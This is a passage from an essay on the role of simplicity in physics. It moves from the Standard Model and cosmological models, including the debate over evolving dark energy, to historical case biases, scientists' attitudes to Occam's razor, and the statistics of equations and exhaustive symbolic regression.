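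The reply is correct about probability, but it doesn't justify physicists' confidence in the LHC. An Occam factor only compares proposed theories, so it can't show that a natural theory exists or that supersymmetry is the right one. The result also depends on which theories are compared. *Bayesian naturalness, simplicity, and testability applied to the B-L MSSM GUT* (2017) shows that the Bayes factor goes against a restricted version of supersymmetry when the rival is a model that treats the energy scale of the weak force as a basic parameter.

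Even after the LHC's results, supersymmetry is still less unnatural than the theory it was meant to improve. If we replace Λ in the simplified formula with a partner mass of 3,000 GeV, the required cancellation is about one part in 1,000 instead of one in 10³². Someone who took the original argument seriously could still reasonably prefer supersymmetry, but would no longer have a good reason to expect its particles at any existing collider.

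### The Standard Model's adjustable parameters

None of these attempts to replace the Standard Model with something more unified has succeeded. The model has 19 adjustable parameters if neutrinos are massless, and at least 26 if they have mass.

| What the parameters describe | Number |
|---|---|
| Strengths of the three forces | 3 |
| Masses of the six quarks | 6 |
| Masses of the electron, muon and tau | 3 |
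| Mixing between types of quark | 4 |
| The Higgs field and Higgs boson | 2 |
| Difference between matter and antimatter in the strong force | 1 |
| Masses of the three neutrinos | 3 |
| Mixing between types of neutrino | 4 |

If neutrinos are their own antiparticles, which experiments haven't settled, there are two more parameters. The parameter for the strong force is puzzling because it could have had any value from zero to about 6, but measurements put it below about 10⁻¹⁰.

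The Standard Model's simplicity lies in its symmetries. Once physicists have specified them and listed the particles, only a few kinds of term can appear in the equations, and three numbers set the strengths of its forces. But 20 of the model's 26 parameters are masses and mixings of quarks, electron-like particles and neutrinos, and no known symmetry determines them. The top quark is about 340,000 times as heavy as the electron, for example, and the model doesn't explain why. The model isn't parsimonious about particles either, since it contains three families of matter particles although ordinary matter needs only the lightest.

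## Simple models of the universe

The Standard Model of particle physics has at least 26 adjustable parameters, but cosmologists can describe the universe as a whole with only six more. They arrived at this description after better data refuted several even simpler models.

### Einstein's constant

In 1917 Einstein applied general relativity to the whole universe. He assumed that matter fills space evenly and, like most astronomers then, that the universe neither grows nor shrinks. His equations didn't allow this, because gravity would pull the matter together. He therefore added a term containing a new number, Λ, the *cosmological constant*. If a is the distance between two typical galaxies and ρ is the density of matter, the acceleration of a obeys

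$$\frac{\ddot a}{a} = -\frac{4\pi G}{3}\,\rho + \frac{\Lambda c^2}{3}$$

Einstein chose Λc² = 4πGρ, which makes the terms cancel. But the balance is unstable, because if the universe grows slightly, ρ falls while Λ stays the same, so the growth speeds up. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that more distant galaxies recede faster, and in 1931 Einstein dropped the constant. He had already complained in 1919 that it spoiled the formal beauty of his theory.

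Most cosmologists now think Λ is not zero, so Einstein's sense of beauty misled him. It isn't obvious, though, which version is simpler. The equation is shorter without Λ, but the principles behind it allow the term, so leaving it out requires the extra assumption that Λ is exactly zero.

### A universe alike at all times

Cosmologists already assumed that the universe looks much the same from every place. In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that it also looks the same at every time. Their *steady-state theory* had more symmetry than the Big Bang theory and needed no beginning. Because expansion thins matter out, the theory required new matter to appear, but only about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, too little for any laboratory to detect. It also avoided a problem with the Big Bang theory, which, at the expansion rate astronomers then accepted,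 implied that the universe was about two billion years old, younger than geologists thought the Earth was.

The steady-state theory made a firm prediction about how many more radio sources a more sensitive survey should find. In a universe that doesn't expand, sources of a given power appear brighter than S out to a distance proportional to S^(−1/2). Their number is proportional to the volume within that distance, or S^(−3/2), so a survey that detects sources ten times fainter should find about 32 times as many. Expansion dims distant sources further, so the steady-state theory predicted fewer than that. In 1955 Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge announced that the real number was far higher, but much of the excess came from errors in the survey. By 1961 better surveys gave about 63 times as many. Radio sources must have been more common or more powerful in the past, so the universe had changed.

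In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported microwaves arriving evenly from all directions, at a temperature about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. Big Bang theorists had predicted such radiation in 1948, as a remnant of a hot early universe. Hoyle and others suggested instead that dust might turn starlight into microwaves. But in 1990 the COBE satellite found that the radiation has almost exactly the spectrum of a body at a single temperature, which is very hard to produce with dust.

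The steady-state theory was a serious rival to the Big Bang and was more symmetrical, but measurements that could have supported it went against it. It did correctly predict that the universe's expansion is accelerating, since a universe that always looks the same must expand that way. Astronomers discovered the acceleration in 1998.

### Flat and full of matter

In 1932 Einstein and Willem de Sitter proposed an even simpler universe, which contained only matter and had no cosmological constant and no curvature of space. The only number left to measure was the expansion rate. Space is flat if the density equals the *critical density*, which depends on that rate.

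Many theorists came to favour this model in the 1980s. Without a cosmological constant, any difference between the actual and critical densities grows with time. For the two to be even roughly equal today, they must have agreed to within about one part in 10¹⁵ one second after the Big Bang. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed an explanation called *inflation*, a burst of extremely fast expansion that would have flattened space.

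Observers had trouble finding enough matter. Galaxy clusters suggested only 20–30% of the critical density, even including dark matter. A flat universe containing only matter would also be about 9.6 billion years old at today's measured expansion rate, younger than the oldest stars appeared to be. In 1990 George Efstathiou and two colleagues argued from the clustering of galaxies that a cosmological constant made up the difference. Few cosmologists took much interest. Only a few dozen people signed up at first when Joshua Frieman and a colleague began planning a workshop on "missing energy" in 1997, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

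In 1998 two teams announced measurements of Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate. Comparing that with how bright they look gives their distance. One team used 16 distant supernovae and 34 nearby ones, and the other used 42 distant ones. The first team's distant supernovae were 10–15% farther away than they would be even in a universe with little matter and no cosmological constant. The flat model with only matter fit worse, and the team ruled it out by at least seven standard deviations. In a universe that is 30% matter and 70% cosmological constant, a supernova whose light left when galaxies were two-thirds as far apart as they are now is about 20% farther away than in the matter-only model, and looks about 30% fainter.

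Two years later, balloon-borne telescopes found that the largest ripples in the microwave background were about one degree across, as expected if space is flat. Theorists had been right that space is flat, but wrong about what fills it. The evidence for flatness is still good, though not perfect. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined 2,884 supernovae with other data and found a curvature of 0.003 ± 0.001, where zero means flat. That is 2.6 standard deviations from flat, but their Bayesian comparison slightly favours a flat universe.

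### Six numbers

The current standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, is named after the cosmological constant, Λ, and *cold dark matter*, which is dark matter that moves slowly. It has six adjustable parameters.

| Parameter | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Density of all matter, as a share of the critical density | 0.30 |
| Density of ordinary matter, as a share of the critical density | 0.05 |
| Present expansion rate | 68 km/s per megaparsec (3.26 million light years) |
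| Typical size of the density variations in the early universe | 1 part in 20,000 |
| Spectral index, which describes how these variations depend on scale (1 means equal strength on all scales) | 0.97 |
| Optical depth, which measures how much of the microwave background later gas scattered | 0.06 |

Dark energy is the general name for whatever makes the universe's expansion accelerate. Its density doesn't need a seventh parameter because, if space is flat, dark energy must make up the 70% of the critical density that matter doesn't.

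With these six numbers, the model reproduces the detailed pattern of ripples in the microwave background, the brightness of supernovae and the way galaxies cluster. It also predicted a slight excess of galaxy pairs at a particular separation, which surveys first detected in 2005. A model with so few parameters can't be adjusted to fit just any set of thousands of measurements, so its success is strong evidence that it is at least approximately correct.

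The count of six depends on some choices. Cosmologists set the curvature to zero, hold dark energy constant, and assume that the early density variations followed a simple mathematical form. Each choice could have been wrong, and cosmologists test them by letting the fixed numbers vary. They also take the laws of gravity and atomic physics, and their parameters, as given.

The model is much less impressive if simplicity means parsimony, or if the goal is understanding. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) gives the contents of the universe as 4.9% ordinary matter, 26.8% dark matter and 68.3% dark energy, so physicists don't know what 95% of it is. Simple estimates from quantum theory make the energy of empty space up to about 10¹²⁰ times too large. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling that the model is "unsatisfactory" because it offers no good explanation of why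 dark energy exists. But a few parameters can describe how something behaves without revealing what it is, as Newton's law of gravity did for two centuries.

The astronomer Avi Loeb argues in Scientific American's *The Simple Truth about Physics* that simplicity has served cosmology well. For decades, he writes, people thought the simple model of the early universe was naive and owed its simplicity to a lack of data. Better data then showed that the universe began in an almost perfectly uniform state. The example is strong because Einstein assumed uniformity in 1917, when astronomers had barely looked beyond our own galaxy. Loeb also criticises theorists who add free parameters to flexible theories such as inflation to fit each new set of data.

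The physicist Jim Al-Khalili, however, argues in *Occam's razor is leading cosmology astray* that the assumption of simplicity is often false, and that a desire for tidy explanations can hide a messier reality. As an example from outside cosmology, he says that creationism is far simpler than Darwin's theory of evolution. That is true only if simplicity means naming few causes, because creationism needs a separate decision by the creator to explain the features of each species.

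Loeb leaves out the static universe, the steady-state theory and the matter-only universe, all of which were simple and wrong. These failures support Al-Khalili's warning, but they don't show that the universe is messy. The model that replaced the matter-only universe kept its flat space and uniform matter, and added one constant.

### Evidence that dark energy is changing

Astronomers may now be putting Λ to the same kind of test that ruled out the matter-only model. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a slight excess of galaxy pairs at one separation, which is now about 490 million light years. Astronomers can measure how large this separation looks at different distances to work out how fast the universe expanded at different times.

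They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 at all times. To test this, they usually let w vary according to

$$w = w_0 + w_a(1 - a)$$

where a is now the size of the universe relative to its present size. This adds two parameters: w₀, the present value of w, and w_a, which determines how w changes. The standard model is the special case w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0.

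The table shows how strongly the data have favoured the two extra parameters, in standard deviations (σ). If dark energy were constant, a 3σ result would occur by chance about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ before they claim a discovery.

| Data | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | | 1.7σ | 1.9σ |
| DESI and microwave background | 2.6σ | 3.1σ | 2.7σ |
| The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.5σ | 2.8σ | 3.0σ |
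| The same, with Union supernovae | 3.5σ | 3.8σ | 3.5σ |
| The same, with Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9σ | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

*Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO* (2025) contains most of the figures for 2024 and 2025, and *DESI DR2 Results IV*, by Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) of the DESI team, contains those for 2026. The strongest result weakened mainly because astronomers recalibrated the supernovae.

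### What two extra parameters cost

Whether the evidence favours changing dark energy depends on how heavily one penalises its two extra parameters, w₀ and w_a. When Camilleri and colleagues combined their supernovae with galaxy surveys and the microwave background, they found a 3.3σ preference for changing dark energy. Its best fit makes the data about 500 times as probable as the best fit with constant dark energy does, but the Bayes factor is only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of change. The Occam factor cancels most of the advantage because the priors let w₀ range from −3 to −0.4 and w_a from −3 to 2, an area several hundred times larger than the region the data allow. Without the microwave background, changing dark energy still fits better, but the Bayes factor is about 12 to 1 in favour of a constant.

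Other Bayesian comparisons also weaken the case for changing dark energy. DESI had reported a 3.1σ preference for change when it combined its data with the microwave background. For the same combination, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026) finds odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favour of a cosmological constant. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) reached a similar result. Zapata, Carrion and Garcia-Arroyo (2026) note in *Early against Late* that the usual significance figures include no penalty for the range of values a parameter could have taken.

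That penalty depends on the priors, as it did for Mercury's orbit. Halving the allowed ranges of both w₀ and w_a would raise the odds from 1.6:1 to about 6:1. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, cite an analysis in which a 3.2σ preference corresponds to odds of 5:1 for change, and say that this conclusion holds for any reasonable priors. The evidence does seem weak under any reasonable priors, but the exact odds depend on which are chosen.

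Akaike's criterion, by contrast, favours dark energy that changes over time, because the better fit to the full data raises the log-likelihood by about 6, while the penalty for two extra parameters is 2. But the criterion does not protect against a calibration error in the supernova measurements. New measurements made in the same way will contain the same error, so a model that has fitted the error will keep predicting them well.

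### The dispute in late 2026

Much of the evidence that dark energy changes comes from a small disagreement about the density of matter. Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, finds that galaxies and supernovae give a density about 2% lower than the microwave background does. Without the microwave background, the preference for changing dark energy is only 1.6σ with the new combined supernova sample and 2.0σ with the Dark Energy Survey's. The 2.0σ preference falls to 0.25σ if he leaves out the nearest supernovae, which other telescopes observed.

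Efstathiou argues that small errors could explain these differences. To be sure that the standard model has failed, astronomers would have to compare the brightness of near and distant supernovae to within about 1%. The optical depth is also hard to measure, and a higher value would lower the density of matter inferred from the microwave background. Adame and colleagues tested this by dropping the data that normally fix the optical depth. The value rose to 0.09, which conflicted with the Planck satellite's measurements, and the resulting density of matter conflicted with the supernova data.

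The DESI team also used hydrogen clouds to measure distances in the universe of about 11 billion years ago. The result agreed very well with the standard model, and was about 2σ from the prediction of the model with changing dark energy, based on other data. However, *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong 2026) combined DESI and supernova data with observations of galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them, and disfavoured constant dark energy by 2.3–2.5σ without using the microwave background. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) adds measurements of how matter bends the microwave background's light, and finds less than 3σ evidence against constant dark energy with two of three supernova samples.

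Keeping the cosmological constant also creates problems. In the standard cosmological model, DESI and the microwave background limit the combined mass of the three neutrinos to less than 0.059 electronvolts, almost exactly the minimum that neutrino oscillations allow. The limit is looser if dark energy can change. Lahav and Shah add that the constant can survive only if one of the three main data sets contains an undiscovered error and the 1.5–3.1σ disagreement between the other two is due to chance.

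But changing dark energy is also more complicated than two extra parameters suggest. The best-fitting values imply that w was once below −1, which means dark energy grew denser as the universe expanded and only more recently began thinning out. The simplest physical theories of changing dark energy, which add one new field, don't allow this. A theory that does would probably need further assumptions. Lahav and Shah also ask why w should average close to −1 if it changes. The known distance to the microwave background partly explains this, because it forces the average to be near −1 unless w changes rapidly. But data that leave out the microwave background give a similar average, −0.96.

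Some of the disagreement comes from different priors. When the DESI team put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, Efstathiou told Schilling that he was even more confident that their interpretation was wrong. A less committed cosmologist, who started out 80% confident in the cosmological constant, would now be about 70% confident using Camilleri and colleagues' odds of 1.6 to 1 for change, or 44% using the odds of 5 to 1 that Lahav and Shah cite. Lahav and Shah estimate that a 5σ result would mean odds of more than 1,000 to 1, which would reduce that confidence to less than half a percent.

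## How far a list of historical cases can be trusted

The table below lists the cases from physics described so far in which two ideas really competed. The simpler idea comes first in each row.

| Simpler idea and its rival | Sense of "simpler" | Did the simpler one win? | What decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus's system v. Ptolemy's | Unification | Yes | New data (phases of Venus) |
| Uniform circles v. Kepler's ellipses | Syntactic simplicity | No | New data (Tycho's positions of Mars) |
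| One law of gravity v. separate laws for the heavens and the Earth | Unification | Yes | Old and new data (the Moon, departures from Kepler's laws) |
| Unseen planet (Neptune) v. altered law of gravity | Syntactic simplicity | Yes | New data (telescope) |
| Unseen planet (Vulcan) v. altered law of gravity | Syntactic simplicity | No | New data (failed searches) and a better theory |
| Matter without atoms v. atoms | Parsimony | No | New data (Brownian motion) |
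| Einstein's relativity v. Lorentz's ether | Parsimony, unification | Yes | Simplicity |
| Nordström's gravity v. general relativity | Syntactic simplicity | No | New data (bending of starlight) |
| Energy conserved only on average v. the neutrino | Parsimony | No | New data (electron energies) |
| Uniform early universe v. irregular one | Symmetry | Yes | New data (microwave background) |
| Steady-state universe v. Big Bang | Symmetry | No | New data (radio sources, microwave background) |
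| Mirror-symmetric laws v. laws that distinguish left from right | Symmetry | No | New data (cobalt-60) |
| Electroweak theory v. separate forces | Unification | Yes | New data (neutral currents, W and Z) |
| Georgi and Glashow's 1972 theory v. electroweak theory | Unification | No | New data (neutral currents) |
| Minimal SU(5) v. Standard Model | Unification | No | New data (no proton decay) |
| Massless neutrinos v. neutrinos with mass | Fewer adjustable parameters | No | New data (oscillation) |
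| Flat space v. curved space | Fewer adjustable parameters | Yes, so far | New data (microwave background) |
| No cosmological constant v. a cosmological constant | Fewer adjustable parameters | No | New data (supernovae) |
| Modified gravity (MOND) v. dark matter | Parsimony | Probably not | Still open |
| Constant dark energy v. changing dark energy | Fewer adjustable parameters | Unknown | Still open |

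The simpler theory won 7 of the 18 settled contests. If simpler theories won four times out of five in general, and these 18 contests were a random sample, they would win 7 or fewer in only about one in 6,000 such samples.

But these cases aren't a random sample, and they aren't independent. The discovery of neutral currents produced both a win and a loss for unification. Einstein and de Sitter's model of the universe also appears twice, because it was right that space is flat but wrong that the universe contains only matter. The score also depends on the rule for admitting cases. It would be 8 to 13 if the table included Kepler's nested solids, Einstein's unified field theories and the omega-minus particle. The first two are left out because they never faced a particular rival, and the third because its main rival had already failed an experiment.

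### Why the score is not a success rate

Textbooks focus on the scientists whose theories won, and often include only the parts of their work that lasted. Most eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning substances give off something called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier held that they combine with oxygen, and he appealed to Occam's razor. If chemistry could manage without phlogiston, he wrote in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it was "infinitely likely" that it did not exist. Textbooks rarely mention that Lavoisier explained heat by a weightless fluid, caloric, which doesn't exist either. In an essay for The Atlantic, the science writer Philip Ball cites the historian Hasok Chang, who thinks that by the standards of the time, phlogiston was "no more mistaken and no less productive" than Lavoisier's oxygen.

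People tend to forget simple ideas that failed. They remember John Dalton for bringing atoms into modern chemistry, but not for his assumption that elements combine in the simplest possible numbers. As the philosopher James McAllister recounts in *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (1989), this assumption led Dalton to give water one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom. Water contains eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight, so on Dalton's assumption an oxygen atom should weigh eight times as much as a hydrogen atom. The real ratio is sixteen, because water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom.

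Forgetting failed theories can inflate a success rate. If physicists propose 100 simple theories and 10 succeed, but books record all the successes and only 10 of the failures, simple theories will seem to succeed half the time. Complicated theories benefit in the same way, so it's hard to say which kind gains more. There is also a bias against simplicity, because surprising failures make good stories. Physicists still talk about the discovery that mirror symmetry fails, but histories rarely mention the many experiments that gave the same result after someone turned the apparatus to face another way, although each was a small success for symmetry.

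Physicists also tidy up the theories that win. In Newton's own version of his theory, nothing else in the theory forces gravity to weaken as the square of the distance. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, describes a later version that Einstein used as an example of increased logical simplicity. It represents gravity by a potential φ that obeys Laplace's equation in empty space. If φ depends only on the distance r from a central body, the equation becomes

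$$\frac{d}{dr}\left(r^2\,\frac{d\varphi}{dr}\right) = 0$$

For a spherically symmetric field, Laplace's equation makes r² dφ/dr constant, so the force, which is proportional to dφ/dr, must weaken as 1/r². Anyone who accepts the equation therefore doesn't have to choose the exponent separately. But Laplace worked about a century after the *Principia*, so this kind of simplicity can't have persuaded Newton's first readers. Physicists seldom rework losing theories into simpler forms, though Einstein and Fokker did find a very compact form for Nordström's.

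Finally, people often decide which theory was simpler after they know which one won. In 1914 Einstein and Max Planck disagreed about whether the simplest physics takes accelerated or unaccelerated motion as basic. According to McAllister, physicists came to share Einstein's view only after the principle behind general relativity had persuaded them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whom McAllister quotes, thought that for any two theories, one can define simplicity to favor either one.

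The table is open to the same manipulation. Kepler needed fewer curves than Copernicus, though each curve was more complex. Atoms and the neutrino explained more than their rivals. General relativity needed no unseen planet near the Sun, and it dropped an assumption that Nordström kept. Each of these is a legitimate way for a theory to be "simpler". Relabeling the five contests accordingly changes the score from 7–11 to 12–6.

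Pitt (2001), in *The Dilemma of Case Studies*, argues that philosophers who use case studies face a dilemma. If a philosopher picks a case because it illustrates a point, they may have distorted the history to fit it. If they start from the case instead, two or three examples are too few to generalise from. Twenty examples are better than three, but only if the choice of examples and labels doesn't depend on the results.

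### Has the razor ever settled a dispute?

Ball also writes that he has "found no single instance" in which Occam's razor settled a debate between rival scientific theories. The razor applies only when two theories make identical predictions and one needs fewer assumptions, and Ball thinks this rarely if ever happens. Rival theories usually differ in which assumptions they make, not just in how many, and their predictions differ slightly, so scientists can test them.

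The table largely supports Ball, since data decided 17 of the 18 settled contests. The exception is Einstein's victory over Lorentz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the most frequently cited examples of the razor's use. According to the encyclopedia, parsimony alone probably doesn't explain the outcome, because Lorentz's theory had other faults. For instance, it implied that only a ruler at rest in the ether measures true lengths, but that nobody could ever find out whether a ruler was at rest. So Ball is right if "the razor" means only a preference for fewer things, but this case is a counterexample if the phrase also covers unifying theories and avoiding undetectable facts.

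Ball could reply that Einstein and Lorentz had the same theory and interpreted it differently, which is close to how Janssen, in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, describes them. Ball himself can think of only one dispute of this kind, the continuing one over quantum mechanics. The theory gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement, but we see just one result. Some physicists add a process, called collapse, that selects it. Others say that every result happens, each in its own universe. Roland Omnès thinks nothing has ever violated Ockham's razor so bluntly as all these universes. Sean Carroll thinks the razor favours them, because they come from a theory with one assumption fewer.

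Even if Ball were entirely right, simplicity could still be a good guide to truth. Data decided nearly every settled contest in the table, so those contests test whether simplicity is a good guide.

### What scientists think simplicity is for

A physicist may also choose the simpler theory without thinking it more likely to be true. Riesch (2010), in *Simple or Simplistic?*, analysed interviews with 40 university scientists in Britain and France. Four were pilot interviews in a British physics and astronomy department. The other 36 were with 16 biologists, 16 physicists and 4 chemists, whom Riesch approached to get a spread of fields, career stages and both sexes. About a third of the interviews took place in Paris.

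Riesch usually asked whether it is sensible to choose the simpler of two theories that describe the evidence equally well. Those who agreed mostly gave practical reasons. In coding the comments, Riesch counted 29 that simple theories are more useful, 21 that they are not more likely to be true, and only 7 that they are more likely to be true.

One biologist said she would probably work with the simpler theory because it was easier for her brain, but would "believe both happily" until evidence ruled one out. A physicist thought the razor could be a trap. He compared it to taking small steps in the right direction, which may lead to the nearest low point instead of the lowest one. A senior biologist thought simple hypotheses were more likely to be true, but called this a gut feeling that he couldn't defend in front of philosophers.

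Riesch found little difference in opinion between disciplines, and no striking differences between men and women or between junior and senior scientists. Chemists were the least likely to agree to an interview, and one of them suggested that chemists worry less about philosophy. In Schindler's survey, which used numerical ratings, natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers also ranked the virtues of theories in very similar orders.

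Riesch wanted to map the variety of opinions, not to measure how common each one is. The people who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested in philosophy, and the tally doesn't show what percentage of all scientists hold each opinion. Interviews also don't reveal how people choose theories at work. Riesch suspects that scientists learn from popular books that good science obeys the razor, and then interpret the razor to fit whatever they already do.

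### Taste that follows success

McAllister thinks that a scientific community learns its taste in theories from experience, by a process he calls the *aesthetic induction*. Scientists first judge theories by how well they fit and predict data. Then, mostly without noticing, they come to value whatever features the successful theories had, in proportion to that success. They find new theories with the same features beautiful.

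Mechanical models are one of McAllister's examples. After Newton, physicists had great success explaining heat, fluids and elasticity by the motions of particles. In 1884 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, told an audience in Baltimore that the test of understanding something in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. This preference for mechanical models faded when it began to stop physicists from accepting theories that worked better. Einstein's change of mind also fits this account, because he distrusted mathematical beauty in 1912 and praised it after general relativity had succeeded.

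If McAllister is right, taste lags behind evidence, and a really new theory will often look ugly at first. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons that physicists still use, is a good example. By the end of the 1940s it could predict the electron's magnetism to within a few parts per million, but its calculations produced infinite quantities, which physicists had to replace with finite ones. In 1950 Paul Dirac told Freeman Dyson that he might have thought the new ideas correct "if they had not been so ugly".

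A taste learned in this way could still help to predict which theories will succeed, if some feature of theories does go with success. Repeated success would reinforce scientists' preference for that feature until their taste settled on it. McAllister sees little evidence that this has happened in any branch of science, because if it had, the benefits of choosing theories by their beauty would be far more obvious. He does think that if two theories differ only in their degree of one particular kind of simplicity, the simpler one in that respect is better supported. But he finds no convincing sign in the historical record that any one kind is the right one to look for.

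McAllister's account has trouble explaining preferences that seem permanent. The ancient Greeks valued simple theories long before there was much scientific success to learn from. McAllister could answer that the meaning of "simplicity" has changed even though the word has not. Copernicus wanted circular motion, Dalton small whole numbers, Ernst Mach a physics without absolute space or atoms, and Einstein as few postulates as possible. Scientists probably didn't learn to want simplicity from experience, though experience may have taught them which kind to want.

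### Is the argument from past success circular?

Suppose historians removed all the distortions and found that the simpler theory had won 80% of the time. A critic could still object that we take simplicity for granted if we conclude from this record that physicists should go on preferring simple theories. The record fits both the rule "simpler theories win" and the rule "simpler theories win until the end of this year, and complicated ones win after that". We dismiss the second rule because it is needlessly complicated. Goldstick argues that all inductive inference relies on simplicity in this sense, so nobody can learn from experience to rely on it without already relying on it.

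One reply is McAllister's defence of the aesthetic induction, which he adapts from the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and D. H. Mellor. If no features of theories go with success, no method of choosing features will work, and we lose nothing by extrapolating from the record. If some do, extrapolation is at least as likely to find them as any other method. This is a reason to track which features have gone with success, but it doesn't show that simplicity will have the best record. Nor does it fully answer the critic, because someone who used the strange rule with the date in it would also be extrapolating from the record.

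A better reply is that the argument involves two preferences. The first is an expectation that things will go on as they have. Experience can't justify this without circularity, but everyone relies on it, including the critic. The second is a preference for particular kinds of theory, such as those with short equations or few kinds of things. Someone who starts with only the first can use the record to test the second, and this isn't circular because the record can count against the second preference. In the table, parsimony lost both of the settled contests that data decided, and its only win was in the contest with Lorentz, which no measurement could decide. Unification won three of the five that data decided.

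The list has far too few cases to establish anything about parsimony or unification, and its labels are open to dispute. Historians could gather better evidence, though. Bolinska and Martin argue in *Negotiating History* that the biases in historical case studies also affect other ways of gaining knowledge. Medical researchers limit such biases by publishing a trial's plan before they see its results. A historian could similarly define one kind of simplicity, choose a period and a rule for listing its disputes, and have people who don't know the outcomes label the simpler side in each. That would be difficult for famous cases, but much easier for the many forgotten disputes in old physics journals.

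## Counting and ranking the equations of physics

Formulas are easier to compare fairly than historical disputes, because a computer can count their symbols and the count doesn't depend on which formulas succeeded. A group of physicists that includes Deaglan Bartlett, Harry Desmond and Pedro Ferreira has counted the symbols in published formulas, and has also generated every short formula of a certain kind to see where the accepted ones rank.

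### The symbols physicists use

Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, took formulas from four collections. They counted the symbols on the right-hand side of each formula, including variables, numbers and operations. Newton's GmM/r², for example, has eight symbols: three variables, one constant, two multiplications, a division and a squaring.

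| Collection | Formulas | Symbols | Average per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* | 100 | 1,173 | 12 |
| Equations named after people, from Wikipedia | 78 | 839 | 11 |
| Proposed energy formulas for the field behind inflation | 71 | 1,371 | 19 |
| *The Cambridge Handbook of Physics Formulas* | 852 | 9,449 | 11 |

Real formulas use a very different mix of symbols from random ones. A symbol can stand alone (like a variable), act on one quantity (like a cosine) or join two (like a plus sign). In long random formulas, each type would make up about a third of the symbols, and all symbols of the same type would be equally common. In real formulas, symbols that act on one quantity make up less than a seventh of the total, or up to a fifth in the inflation collection. Multiplication accounts for 22% of the symbols in the Feynman formulas, compared with about 7% expected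 in random formulas with the same set of symbols.

Constantin and colleagues then ranked the symbols from most to least common. Word frequencies in ordinary language roughly follow *Zipf's law*: the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The symbols in physics equations follow an exponential law instead. In three of the collections, the frequency of the symbol with rank r is proportional to e^(−r/3), so each symbol is about 72% as common as the one before. The table compares both laws with the symbol frequencies in the handbook, starting each law from the actual frequency of the most common symbol.

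| Rank | Handbook | Exponential law | Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 22% | 19% | 14% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.1% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 0.09% | 0.05% | 1.4% |

The Bayes factor favours the exponential law over Zipf's by more than 10¹⁰ to 1 in every collection. A version of Zipf's law with an extra parameter does better, but the exponential law is still favoured by at least 600 to 1. The handbook also contains many very rare symbols, which might fit a law with a longer tail.

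### What the pattern is evidence of

Part of the explanation is that quantities have units. A physicist can multiply a mass by a speed but can't add them, and can take the cosine of a pure number but not of a length. This makes multiplication and division common and most other functions rare. Constantin and colleagues also mention habit and ease of communication, and suggest that there might be a "meta-law" about the form that laws of nature take. To test this, they propose letting a computer evolve formulas that only have to fit physical data, and they report that preliminary experiments support the idea. But any such experiment needs a list of allowed symbols, which will influence the result.

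The 71 formulas in the inflation collection follow nearly the same pattern, with e^(−r/4) in place of e^(−r/3). They all describe the same quantity, so at most one of them can be exactly right. A pattern found in formulas that are almost all false can't be a mark of truth. It more likely reflects the rules and habits by which physicists write formulas, whether or not the formulas are true.

The count also leaves out every equation that contains a derivative or an integral. That excludes Maxwell's equations, Einstein's field equations and most of the other basic laws whose simplicity physicists admire. Most of the remaining equations are consequences of those laws in special situations. Even these are a biased sample, because textbook and handbook authors favor formulas that are short enough to print and use. No physics handbook prints astronomers' best formulas for the Moon's position, for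 example, which have thousands of terms.

### Trying every short formula

*Symbolic regression* avoids this bias because it starts from data instead of published formulas. A computer program searches for a formula that fits the data, varying the form of the formula as well as the values of its parameters. Most programs start with random formulas, keep the ones that fit best, and make new ones by altering them or swapping parts between them. They can easily miss a good formula. In a test Desmond describes, five leading programs were given 100,000 exact points from a bell curve, and only one found the formula, in a needlessly long version.

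*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) describes a program that tries every formula up to a set length, so that it misses none. The user picks the building blocks, for example a variable x, adjustable parameters, the four operations of arithmetic, inverses and powers. The program then builds every valid formula with up to ten symbols. This produces 5.2 million formulas, but many are the same formula written differently, such as x + θ and θ + x. The program removes the duplicates it can find and fits each of the remaining 134,000 or so to the data. The number of formulas grows exponentially with length, so ten symbols is close to the practical limit.

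The program then ranks the formulas by *description length*, the amount of information needed to state a formula and then the data with its help. Suppose a physicist wants to send a colleague a long table of measurements. Sending a formula first saves space if it fits well, because only small corrections have to follow. A formula that is itself very long saves nothing. The score is

$$L = -\log \mathcal{L}_{\max} + k\log n + \sum_j \log c_j + \sum_i \log\frac{2|\theta_i|}{\Delta_i}$$

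and lower is better. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the *nat*, which equals about 1.44 bits.

- The first term is the cost of the corrections. 𝓛_max is the likelihood at the best fit, and a worse fit makes this term larger.
- The second is the cost of the formula's structure. It has k symbols of n different kinds, and it takes log n nats to say which kind each one is.
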